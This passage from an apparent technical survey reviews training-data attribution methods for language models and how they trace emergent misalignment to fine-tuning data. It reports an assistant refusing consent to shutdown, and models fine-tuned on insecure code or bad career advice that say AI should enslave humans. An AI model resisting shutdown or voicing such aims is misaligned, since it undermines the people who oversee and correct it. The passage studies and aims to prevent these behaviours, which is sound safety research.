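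The main result was that the highest-scoring training texts were closer in meaning to the query when the model was larger. For one query, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down. In the 810-million-parameter model, the top texts shared words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but were unrelated to its meaning. In the largest model, the top text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

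To save more computation, some researchers score only a few layers. Grosse and colleagues found that influence is spread about evenly across layers on average, so scoring only a few can miss relevant texts. Earlier work had recommended the first layer, which turns tokens into vectors. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) found the middle attention layers more useful for detecting corrupted training examples in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

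Model size alone no longer prevents researchers from computing attribution scores. Liu and colleagues ran several of these methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four graphics processors, although each timing run scored only 512 training texts.

### Self-influence and Cook's distance

An example's self-influence is its score when the query is its own loss, with the sign reversed to make it positive:

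∇L(z)′Q⁻¹∇L(z).

Self-influence measures how strongly extra weight on an example would improve the model's fit to that example. In least squares, with half the sum of squared residuals as the loss, self-influence is eᵢ²hᵢ. Cook's distance is this quantity divided by ps²(1 − hᵢ)², so self-influence is the closest to Cook's distance of the scores used for neural networks. Self-influence lacks the divisor, and this matters in the five-point data.

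| x | Residual | Leverage | Self-influence | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.96 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 2 | −0.24 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 10 | −0.48 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 17.25 |

The point at x = 10 has by far the largest Cook's distance but only the third-largest self-influence. Likewise, a text that a large model has memorised can have a self-influence close to zero even if deleting it would remove the memorised passage. High self-influence works better for finding wrong labels, which usually leave a large error, but it cannot distinguish a wrong label from a correct but rare example.

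### Why large gradients rank high

The absolute value of a score is at most the square root of the product of the training example's self-influence and the query's. An example with low self-influence therefore cannot score high even if it closely matches the query, so examples with high self-influence can rank near the top for many unrelated queries.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured this overlap in an image classifier by listing the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. The lists contained only 4,869 different images, and the classifier gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.51, so many were mislabelled or unusual.

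For text, scores are also biased towards long passages, because a passage's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. If all token gradients have the same norm, the gradient of a 2,048-token passage is 16 times as large as that of an 8-token passage when the token gradients are orthogonal, and 256 times as large when they point the same way. Chang and colleagues found that scores without normalisation often picked out long, irrelevant passages.

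Barshan and colleagues proposed relative influence, which divides each score by the square root of the example's self-influence. It ranks examples by how much each would change the query for a given overall change in the model. With relative influence, the lists contained about 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.93. TrackStar scales gradients to length one, which has the same effect because the squared length of a gradient after multiplication by R^(−1/2) is its self-influence under that curvature. The score becomes a cosine, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors.

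Relative influence does not estimate the effect of deletion. In least squares, dividing by |eᵢ|√hᵢ cancels the size of the residual. For the prediction at x = 7, the point at x = 10 has a relative influence of magnitude 0.58. Raising its observed value from 4 to 9.99 would put it almost on the line through the other points. The effect of deleting it would fall from 3.36 to 0.006, but the magnitude of its relative influence would still be 0.58.

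Barshan and colleagues saw a similar difference when they retrained a classifier of handwritten digits. Removing the image with the highest relative influence changed the model about a tenth as much as removing the one with the highest ordinary influence. This is expected, since the method is designed to find examples specific to a query. But a developer who wants to predict the effect of removing a set of texts has to put the lengths back into the normalised scores before adding them up.

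Normalisation can also favour very short texts. Suppose one text consists of a single token whose gradient points in the same direction as the query's. Another contains that token and 99 others, whose gradients have the same length but are orthogonal to the query's and to one another. Both texts have the same raw score, but the first has a cosine of 1 and the second has a cosine of 0.1. The extra tokens lower the score without making the relevant token less useful for training.

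Long texts can still rank high if they are repetitive. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to trace a model's wrong answer that the word "Présent" is English. One of the top passages was a website notice repeating that an entry "is only available in" English and other languages.

### Whether better curvature gives better scores

Chang and colleagues also tested how much each part of TrackStar contributes. For each of 5,415 facts, such as the country a college is in, they ranked 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. They measured how high the first sentence stating the fact ranked, scoring 1 for first place, 0.5 for second, and so on, and averaging over the facts. They also measured how much the fact's probability rose after one more training step on a top-ranked sentence.

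| Method | Rank measure | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% |
| Inner product of projected gradients | 0.064 | 0.35% |
| The same, scaled to length one | 0.266 | 0.65% |
| The same, with autocorrelation | 0.290 | 0.85% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% |
| Keyword search | 0.592 | 0.41% |

Scaling helped more than the curvature correction on both measures. TRAK failed largely because it lacked scaling and used one average error for a whole sentence instead of a separate error for each token. Keyword search was better at finding sentences that state a fact, but training on TrackStar's choices raised the fact's probability more than twice as much as training on keyword search's. That test added only one training step to a finished model, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the sentences had been missing from the start.

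*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) used networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian and compared the scores with the results of retraining on random halves of the data. More accurate curvature generally gave more accurate scores. The exact Hessian gave the most accurate scores or close to it, followed in order by the Gauss–Newton matrix, the Gauss–Newton matrix without curvature between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

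They then divided the total curvature error and the total loss of accuracy among the approximations. The table shows the shares for an eight-layer network. A negative share means that accuracy improved slightly.

| Approximation | Curvature error, 10 passes | Accuracy lost, 10 passes | Curvature error, 1,000 passes | Accuracy lost, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
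| Ignoring curvature between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Gauss–Newton within layers to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

The largest curvature errors did not always reduce accuracy the most. After 1,000 passes through the data, ignoring curvature between layers accounted for 8% of the curvature error but almost half of the lost accuracy. Hong and colleagues attribute most of the error and most of the lost accuracy to the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC, but in their results that step never accounts for more than 46% of the lost accuracy.

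In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver similar to LiSSA. The solver works with the whole Gauss–Newton matrix, so it can recover some of the curvature between layers. According to Hong and colleagues, this improved attribution on several kinds of network.

It is uncertain how far these results extend to language models. Hong and colleagues trained on 1,617 8-by-8-pixel images of digits and discarded nearly flat directions instead of damping them. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC on language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They left out EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction because it did not clearly improve attribution. This does not directly conflict with Hong and colleagues' finding,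 because Sindlinger and colleagues compressed and normalised the gradients and checked whether top-ranked texts contained a particular fact or grammatical pattern. A correction can improve predictions of retraining without ranking more of those texts near the top.

A more accurate curvature estimate also cannot fix a poorly chosen query. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly on most of the tasks they tested. They blamed errors in the inverse curvature and incomplete training, but considered it a more fundamental problem that a change in a model's parameters does not necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

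## Tests of whether scores predict what retraining does

An attribution score for a large language model combines several approximations, and no theory gives the size of their total error, so researchers check scores by experiment. Some experiments retrain the model without certain examples, while others only check whether the top-ranked texts are relevant. A method can therefore do well on one kind of test and badly on another.

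### What each kind of test measures

The most direct test removes one example at a time, retrains the model, and computes the rank correlation between the scores and the changes in the model's output on the query. It needs at least one training run for every removal, and differences between random seeds can hide the effect of a single removal.

The linear datamodelling score tests groups of examples, which have larger effects than single examples. For each random subset of the training data, it compares the result of retraining on that subset with the sum of its examples' attribution scores.

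The five-point regression is small enough to do this by hand. The query is the slope, and the scores are the first-order estimates. Each subset leaves out two of the five points. Ranking the subsets by the sum of the estimated effects of leaving out those two points gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the scores of the three that remain.

| Points left out | Predicted change in slope | Actual change in slope | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
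|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 and x = 2 | −0.067 | −0.187 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 2 and x = 4 | −0.010 | +0.004 | 2 | 2 |
| x = 1 and x = 10 | 0 | +0.720 | 3 | 4 |
| x = 3 and x = 4 | +0.010 | +0.021 | 4 | 3 |

Only two neighbouring ranks change places, so the correlation is 0.8. Across all ten possible subsets it is 0.91. Four of those ten leave out the point at x = 10. Leaving it out raises the slope by 0.72, but the estimates for those four subsets predict a rise of at most 0.07. The linear datamodelling score can therefore be high even when the estimates have very large errors for the example that matters most.

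According to *DATE-LM*, this test takes hundreds of training runs, so it is feasible only for small language models. Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining once takes far less compute, and it is also what a developer would do in practice. But if the behaviour doesn't change, the cause could be masking rather than wrong scores.

The test that takes the least compute involves no retraining. Researchers plant or label training examples that carry a certain fact or property, then count how many of them rank near the top by attribution score.

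### Simpler methods that attribution has to beat

A result on any of these tests means little without a comparison. The minimum comparison is removing data at random, because removing any examples changes a model somewhat. Another standard comparison is BM25, a keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Researchers can also compare texts by the model's internal representations of them, or have a language model judge each text directly. None of these methods estimates the effect of training on a text, so if one of them does as well as an attribution method, the test has not shown that the attribution method's extra computation was worthwhile.

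*DATE-LM* mixed fewer than 100 unsafe exchanges into 10,000 ordinary ones, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and ranked the exchanges. It then repeated the test with about 100 safe refusals of harmful requests added. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if all the unsafe exchanges rank first and below 0.01 for a random order. The table gives averages over three sets of unsafe exchanges for fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. LESS is a form of gradient similarity that first adjusts each training gradient as the training algorithm Adam would. Wildguard is a language model trained to recognise unsafe text.

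| Method | Ordinary exchanges only | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Wildguard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity, scaled to length one | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient similarity, unscaled | 0.371 | 0.234 |

The refusals resemble the unsafe exchanges in subject and style, and the gradient methods often confused the two, while Wildguard rarely did. A direct judge was therefore more reliable than attribution for finding unsafe text, although the gradient methods found one of the three unsafe sets almost perfectly on the smaller models.

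The choice of query mattered even more. The earlier results used reference answers written in advance as queries. When the researchers instead used unsafe answers from the fine-tuned Pythia-1B itself, LESS fell from 1.000 to 0.002 on one of the data sets, no better than a random order, and the other gradient methods failed there too. This is a serious weakness because an investigator usually starts from something the model has said.

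Finding unsafe examples is a different task from finding the examples that make a model unsafe. For each method, the researchers also removed the 30 highest-ranked exchanges, fine-tuned again, and had GPT-4o grade the new model's answers. The table gives the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that received the worst possible grade, with one column for each source of unsafe exchanges.

| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
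|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40.7 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| Without LESS's top 30 | 22.7 | 72.0 | 55.3 |
| Without Wildguard's top 30 | 27.3 | 86.0 | 58.7 |
| Without representation similarity's top 30 | 29.3 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
| Without any unsafe exchanges | 32.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |

LESS produced the safest model of the three methods in every column, although it was the worst at picking out unsafe exchanges. This suggests that it found the exchanges with the most effect on the model, but the evidence is weak. Removing 30 exchanges made the model safer on ToxicChat than removing all 97 unsafe ones, and one of the removals made it less safe on JailbreakBench by 14 points. Differences of this size are probably due to chance. The researchers averaged over five rounds of answers but report no repeated training runs, and they did not include a random removal of 30 exchanges for comparison.

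Methods for selecting useful training data did little or no better than random selection. Llama 3 8B averaged 59.6 on school mathematics problems across three random selections of instruction data. LESS scored 59.5 and gradient similarity scored 57.8, with about eleven times as much computation. A method based on the model's representations matched random selection on mathematics and beat it by one or two points on two other tests.

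### Single removals along a fixed training path

Liu and colleagues measured how well attribution scores predict the effect of removing single examples in models with up to seven billion parameters. They trained each of three pretrained models further on 512 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each, which took only 16 updates. For each of 50 randomly chosen passages, they repeated the run with only that passage removed from its batch and measured the change in loss on 64 new passages. For each new passage, they then ranked the 50 removed passages by the change in loss and compared this ranking with the ranking by attribution score.

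The table gives the average rank correlation, followed by the time needed to score all 64 queries on one graphics processor. AdamW-influence tracks each passage's effect through the later updates. Its less demanding versions use only a random sample of the gradient's entries. A dash means the calculation did not fit on the hardware.

| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
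| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 (19 min) | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, larger sample | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (1.7 min) | 0.633 (2.8 min) |
| AdamW-influence, smaller sample | 0.680 (10 s) | 0.526 (51 s) | 0.437 (1.2 min) |
| MAGIC | 0.833 (21 min) | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 (14 min) | 0.275 (7.8 h) | – |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (7.5 min) | 0.402 (57 min) |
| EK-FAC, projected gradients | 0.699 (15 s) | 0.420 (50 s) | 0.303 (2.1 min) |
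| TrackStar | 0.523 (34 s) | 0.332 (4.8 min) | 0.374 (6.1 min) |

If the scores and the effects are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.85 means that the scores put about 17% of pairs in the wrong order. The share is about 27% at 0.63 and about 37% at 0.37, compared with 50% for random scores. So the best result for the seven-billion-parameter model is quite informative, but singling out one passage on that basis would be risky.

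Methods that follow the training path mostly did better than methods that use only the final model. The exception is SOURCE, which did well on GPT-2 but fell below every other method on Qwen2.5-1.5B after almost eight hours of computation. The test favours methods that follow the training path because it keeps the order of the data and all random choices fixed. These methods also need records from training, so an investigator who has only the finished model could use EK-FAC or TrackStar but not AdamW-influence.

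Even MAGIC's exact derivative reached only 0.833. The effects of removing single passages are so small that curvature or rounding errors could easily reorder them. With only one training seed per model, the difference between 0.833 and 0.845 is too small to rank the two leading methods.

### Training with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues instead used retraining to establish where a model had learned something before testing whether attribution could find the source. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. For each of four grammatical phenomena, they trained a second model without the sentences that contain it. They did the same for facts, for which they also used a model trained on Wikipedia.

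The grammar tests consist of pairs of sentences, only one of which is correct.

- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- Negative polarity: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
- "There" with quantifiers: "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- Question word order: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"

A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. For facts, it has to rank the right answer above as many as 60 alternatives in three differently worded sentences.

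The researchers kept only the items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each item, they scored a sample of about five million training sentences with gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC. They subtracted each sentence's score for the wrong version from its score for the right one, then counted how many of the ten sentences with the largest differences contained the phenomenon or fact. The table shows the best result among the three methods for the models trained on the most text.

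| Property | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Share of top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% |
| Question word order | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| Negative polarity | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | at most 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | at most 26% |

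K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena, and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. All the methods usually gave higher average scores to sentences with the property than to others, so even the poor results are better than chance.

The highest figure, 86%, comes from only the small minority of "there" items that filtering affected. The filtered model still passed 91.3% of the "there" items, probably because the filter missed some relevant sentences.

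BM25 recovered reflexives perfectly, but this task is easy for a keyword search. The two sentences in a pair differ only in a word such as "himself", so after the subtraction BM25 looks for that word, and sentences containing it are very likely to contain a reflexive. BM25 matched the best attribution method on question word order and did worse on the rest. For a fact such as Paris being in France rather than Germany, the subtraction leaves BM25 searching for "France", whether or not the sentence mentions Paris.

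Many of the sentences counted as misses for the attribution methods were related to the phenomenon. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn to match a pronoun to a noun. But the filtered model had also trained on such sentences, and its accuracy on reflexives was no better than guessing. These sentences may contribute to what the full model learned, but they were not enough on their own.

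The subtraction also requires a matching wrong version of the model's output, which someone investigating that output rarely has. Ranking by the correct sentence alone gave similar results for facts, "there" sentences and question word order, but was not enough for reflexives or negative polarity.

### Why removing the facts changed so little

Filtering out the sentences behind the facts lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points for the openly licensed text and 3.2 points for Wikipedia. The drops were small partly because the full models got only about a fifth of the facts right to begin with, even though Sindlinger and colleagues counted only facts whose two entities appeared together at least ten times in the training text.

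The net change combines losses and gains. In the openly licensed text, 601 facts met this condition, and the full model got about 113 of them right. The filtered model got 52 of those wrong, nearly half, but got about 30 others right that the full model had missed. For Wikipedia, the full model got about 660 right, and the filtered model lost 261 of those and gained about 158 others. The researchers attribute the gains to the removal of rival answers. For instance, a model that used to give Warsaw as the Czech capital may give Prague once the sentences about Warsaw are removed.

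More than half of the known facts survived, although the filter removed every sentence it could find that mentioned both entities in a fact, as well as sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was rare. Doing the same for common entities such as France would have removed much of the corpus, so a model can still learn that "France" is a frequent answer to questions about countries and sometimes guess correctly. Some facts also appear under names that the filter did not recognise.

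This makes the low precision for facts hard to interpret. A training sentence counted as a hit only if it named both entities. In the Wikipedia model, 19% of K-FAC's top ten did so, while 66% named just one. If the model answers partly from such associations, a sentence that names only the answer can influence it, and the test wrongly counts that sentence as an error. The researchers had already set aside the facts that survived filtering, but their filter also removed many single-entity sentences, so even a lost fact might have depended on those.

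Some of the misses do look like errors. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers blame scaling gradients to length one, which favours very short texts.

Some facts would probably have changed even without filtering, because the researchers used one seed for each comparison and shuffled the data for the two models independently. Training a second full model on reshuffled data would show how many. The test also removes the filtered sentences as a group, rather than the ten top-ranked sentences alone. Removing only those ten would probably make little difference when the corpus contains thousands like them.

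### Stating a fact and changing the model

Chang and colleagues evaluated TrackStar with two measures, the rank of supporting passages and the effect of one more training step. Together, these distinguish texts that state a fact from texts that make the model more likely to produce it. A text that states a fact may not change a model that already knows it, and the model can become more likely to produce the fact after training on a text that never states it.

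Training on sentences known to state a fact raised the fact's probability by an average of 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences that TrackStar ranked highest. In a search of all 365 million passages of the model's pretraining data, the keyword search method BM25 ranked a supporting passage higher on average than TrackStar did. But training on BM25's top passages raised the probability by only 0.83 points, compared with 2.11 for TrackStar's.

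The second measure favours gradient methods because it tests the effect of one small training step, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. TrackStar's advantage over BM25 on this measure therefore shows only that the calculation works at the final checkpoint.

Some of the top passages suggest how a text can affect a model's answer without stating the fact. For the question of where Alemayehu Shumye died, TrackStar's first result was about a different Alemayehu, a professor from Ethiopia's diaspora in California. The model may have connected the name with Ethiopia and guessed the capital, Addis Ababa. For the fact that a poet's native language was Dutch, the first passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other results had no visible connection to the fact. For the city where Cadillac was founded, TrackStar returned a podcast announcement about comics.

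Larger models and longer training brought the two measures closer together, as supporting passages moved up TrackStar's ranking. Even for the largest model, TrackStar put a supporting passage in the top ten for only 51.5% of facts. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025) found something similar with EK-FAC in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the study used models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and documents supporting a fact appeared in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

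Such results depend heavily on the number of candidates. When Chang and colleagues gave TRAK about 300 distractors for each fact, its average reciprocal rank was 0.401, but with 19.6 million sentences it fell to 0.001. A method's success at picking the right text out of a few hundred is therefore poor evidence of how well it would search a real corpus.

Shared wording can also make the task too easy for keyword search, and the planted false facts in *DATE-LM* are meant to avoid this. For Pythia-1B, LESS's top 50 included 50% of the altered examples responsible for the model's false answers, and BM25's top 50 included 31%. Removing examples and retraining supported the attribution methods here too. However, for Llama-3.1-8B, the best gradient method found 62.6% and representation similarity found 62.5%, so using gradients gave no measurable improvement over comparing the model's representations.

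In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) avoided the problem of unknown sources by inventing the facts. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that do not exist, then trained nine open models on them. They also wrote decoys that kept an article's subject and much of its wording but deleted or altered the facts needed to answer the test questions. The best of eleven text-search methods placed a true source in the top ten for 55.7% of answers to plain questions and 12.0% of answers to indirectly worded ones. A ranker that Li and colleagues trained on labelled pairs of answers and sources reached 77.2% and 17.7%.

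The true source is certain in this benchmark, but the researchers did not test influence functions or retrain any model with an article removed. They warn against treating a high rank as proof that a document caused an answer. Paraphrases of an article also count as correct sources, and the models had trained on them, so removing only the article might not change the answer.

### Where agreement is high and where it is low

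Scores agree best with the results of retraining when the retrained model follows almost the same training path as the original. With a fixed seed, a fixed data order and a short run, methods that track the path reached an agreement of 0.83 to 0.85 for single passages in GPT-2. MAGIC did better still on random groups in a short fine-tuning run. Influence functions also ranked groups well in logistic regression, where the training path does not matter.

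Scores computed only from the finished model agree moderately with the results of retraining, even when the retraining keeps the path fixed. EK-FAC's correlations for the two larger models, for example, are 0.30 to 0.43. Li, Zhao and colleagues concluded in 2024 that influence functions perform poorly on most language-model tasks. These correlations qualify that conclusion, because the scores carry information about short training runs. But the results on unsafe exchanges support the group's doubts about using such scores to detect a particular kind of text.

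Attribution scores often agree poorly with retraining results when researchers retrain on very different data or let the seed vary, as in the test by Kreer and colleagues on random halves of a small language model's data. Their agreement for full-scale pretraining is unknown.

The career experiment has features of both the easier and the harder cases. It involves a short run on a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model, much like the run in which the best method reached 0.633. But a developer who drops some of the exchanges will normally retrain with a new seed and judge the new model by its answers to open questions, not by its loss on a fixed text.

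## Tracing misbehaviour to post-training data

Post-training, which covers fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, should be where attribution has the best chance of explaining misbehaviour. The data sets are small enough for a developer to score every example, and the runs are short enough to repeat without the highest-scoring examples.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, also occurs outside career advice. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave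 humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. With GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%. The fine-tuned models usually still refused explicit requests for harmful help, unlike models trained to comply with them.

Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content of its replies. If so, the effect of a training reply depends on its prompt. A search for training texts that resemble the harmful answers would fail, because the training data contain only code.

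### Which bad advice matters most

In the career experiment, Paulo and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its grade was below 3. More than 95% of Olmo's answers were aligned before fine-tuning, but about 45% were misaligned afterwards. The researchers then removed a fifth of the 5,900 exchanges, chosen in several ways, and trained again. For comparison with attribution, they also ranked the exchanges with Wildguard, the model that recognises unsafe text. Wildguard classified every exchange as unsafe, so they used the probabilities behind its classifications.

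| Exchanges removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| 20% at random | Almost unchanged |
| 20% most influential | About 40% |
| 20% least influential | Almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful according to Wildguard | No significant change |
| 20% least harmful according to Wildguard | About 47% |

Removing the most influential fifth of the exchanges prevented only about one in nine misaligned answers. Removing the least influential fifth increased misaligned answers by about twice as much. The least influential exchanges do less harm than the rest, though a model trained only on them still becomes misaligned.

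The results hardly changed when the researchers repeated some of the remaining exchanges to keep the number of updates constant, so shorter training does not explain them. An exchange's length and the model's loss on it predicted little. EK-FAC did slightly better than gradient similarity. The pattern was the same for bad advice about cars and education.

The ranking was also informative between its two extremes. Paulo and colleagues divided the exchanges into tenths by score and trained a model on each. The misalignment rate generally fell from one tenth to the next, starting about 20 percentage points above the rate for a random tenth and ending about 20 points below it.

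This was a hard test for Wildguard, because all the advice was bad. In another experiment, the researchers mixed bad and good advice in equal parts. Wildguard ranked a bad example above a good one in 99.98% of pairs, and EK-FAC in 91.7%. Even so, removing EK-FAC's top fifth reduced misalignment slightly more than removing Wildguard's. Attribution therefore captured something about an example's effect that a judgement of its harmfulness missed. *DATE-LM* provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

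### What the ranking leaves unexplained

EK-FAC ranked the landscaper's exchange among the ten most influential and the engineer's among the ten least influential. The top ten also include advice to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. In the bottom ten, an experienced analyst asks for a rigorous course in risk analysis, and the reply suggests beginner's Excel classes. The most influential replies look more absurd than the least influential ones, which could almost pass for poor but sincere advice.

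Paulo and colleagues tested this impression by having a language model grade each exchange for wrongness, overconfidence, potential harm, subtlety and the user's vulnerability. Influence correlated moderately with wrongness and overconfidence. But choosing training data by these grades changed the misalignment rate less than choosing by influence, so the grades miss something that affects misalignment. The researchers have no convincing explanation for what the grades miss.

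Some exchanges may cause less general misalignment partly because they are less effective at teaching the model to give bad career advice. After training on only the least influential fifth of the exchanges, the model gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% after training on all of them.

The scores also don't show how exchanges interact. Training on 295 exchanges, a random 5%, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all 5,900. If every exchange contributed a fixed amount, 295 would have had a twentieth of the effect. Most of the data must therefore be redundant once the model has seen a few hundred examples, so masking is likely to be severe. Masking could explain why removing the top fifth had so little effect, even though the choice of exchanges mattered in small sets, where one selection of 5% produced a misalignment rate of up to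 60% and another produced only 20%.

### Rankings that differ between models

Paulo and colleagues repeated the filtering on ten other Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All became misaligned after training on bad advice. In every case, removing the most influential fifth of the training data left a less misaligned model than removing the least influential fifth.

Those exchanges differed from model to model. For the advice about cars, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, correlations in that range mean that two models rank 29% to 40% of pairs of exchanges in opposite orders. For career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so seed noise explains only part of the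 difference between models.

Retraining confirmed that the differences between models' scores affect how well filtering works. When the researchers filtered Olmo's data using scores from a Qwen or Llama model, the gap between removing the most and the least influential exchanges was usually smaller than with Olmo's own scores. Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B also generally did best with their own scores. Models from the same family did not consistently agree more than models from different families.

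We should expect some disagreement, because the gradients and the curvature both come from the model. One model may already assign high probability to a piece of advice, while another has to change a lot to reproduce it. Influence also depends on the model in regression, where replacing x with its logarithm changed the influence of the point at x = 10. Estimation error may also contribute, since nobody has measured the true effect of any single exchange.

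What the model learned before the narrow fine-tuning also affects where the misalignment appears. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before this fine-tuning and used it to partly predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards.

### A direction in place of a text

The choice of query can also change the ranking. If the query is a single harmful answer, its gradient reflects everything in that answer, including its subject and style. Paulo and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each answer by its grade minus the average grade. If two answers to the same question have grades of 1 and 7, their weights are −3 and +3, so whatever their gradients have in common, such as the effect of writing in English or giving advice, cancels out.

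This query did not depend much on the choice of questions. Building it from 22 of the 44 questions gave almost the same filtering results as using all of them. A query built only from safety questions also worked for questions about the model's worldview, though one built from worldview questions worked slightly better.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept as the query instead of the answer. A layer of a language model represents a text by a list of numbers, its activations a. A direction v is another list of the same length, chosen so that the inner product v′a is high when the text has some property, such as malice. The query is v′a for a test text x. A training example's score estimates how much the example strengthens the concept inside the model.

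This formulation also shows how simpler methods are related to influence functions. Let Jₓ contain the derivatives of the activations on x with respect to the parameters, and let J_z contain the same derivatives for training example z. Let g be the gradient of the loss on z with respect to its activations. By the chain rule, the query's gradient is Jₓ′v and the training example's gradient is J_z′g, for the parameters up to the chosen layer. Later parameters cannot affect the query directly. With Q as the curvature of the training loss, the influence score is

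−v′JₓQ⁻¹J_z′g.

Kowal and colleagues simplify this in four steps.

1. Replace Q with the identity matrix, as gradient similarity does. This leaves −v′Mg, where M = JₓJ_z′.
2. Replace M with the identity matrix too. The score becomes −v′g, and no parameter gradients are necessary.
3. Since −g is the direction in which training would push the activations, replace it with the difference between the activations on the training reply and on the model's own reply to the same prompt. The result, v′(a_train − a_own), is called the projection difference.
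4. Leave out the model's own reply. This gives v′a_train, the vector filter, which is a simple linear probe.

Each step can lose something important. M describes how a push on one activation during training moves another activation on the test text. Suppose v picks out the first of two activations, and training pushes only the second, by 2. If the entry of M that links them is 0.5, the first activation moves by 1, but after step 2 the predicted movement is zero. Step 4 introduces another error, because a training reply can score high even if the model would have written much the same reply without training. The derivation shows what a probe ignores but doesn't bound the error, so the probes need their own retraining tests.

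The time to score 1,000 training examples was as follows.

| Method | Query | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Text | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Direction | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | Direction | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | Direction | 57 seconds |

Concept Influence is no faster than an ordinary influence function, but the projection difference is about 8 times as fast and the vector filter about 20 times. Their advantage is larger in practice, because these times leave out the initial curvature calculation, which only Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions need.

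### What the direction finds

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with four data sets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics with mistakes. Half the examples in each set were harmless. They ranked the examples by influence on "evil" or on sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), then removed some and retrained the models.

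Concept Influence performed best overall, ahead of ordinary influence functions. When trained on insecure code, Qwen2.5-7B had an evil score of about 1 out of 100 with the full data set and about 10 with a small subset of high-influence examples. But half of each data set was harmless, so a method could do well by separating good examples from bad, which is easier than ranking the uniformly bad advice that Paulo and colleagues used.

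The probes did better than influence functions when the training data resembled the behaviour, as with medical advice and opinions. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes. A wrong sum presumably contains little that looks malicious, even if training on many wrong sums makes a model worse.

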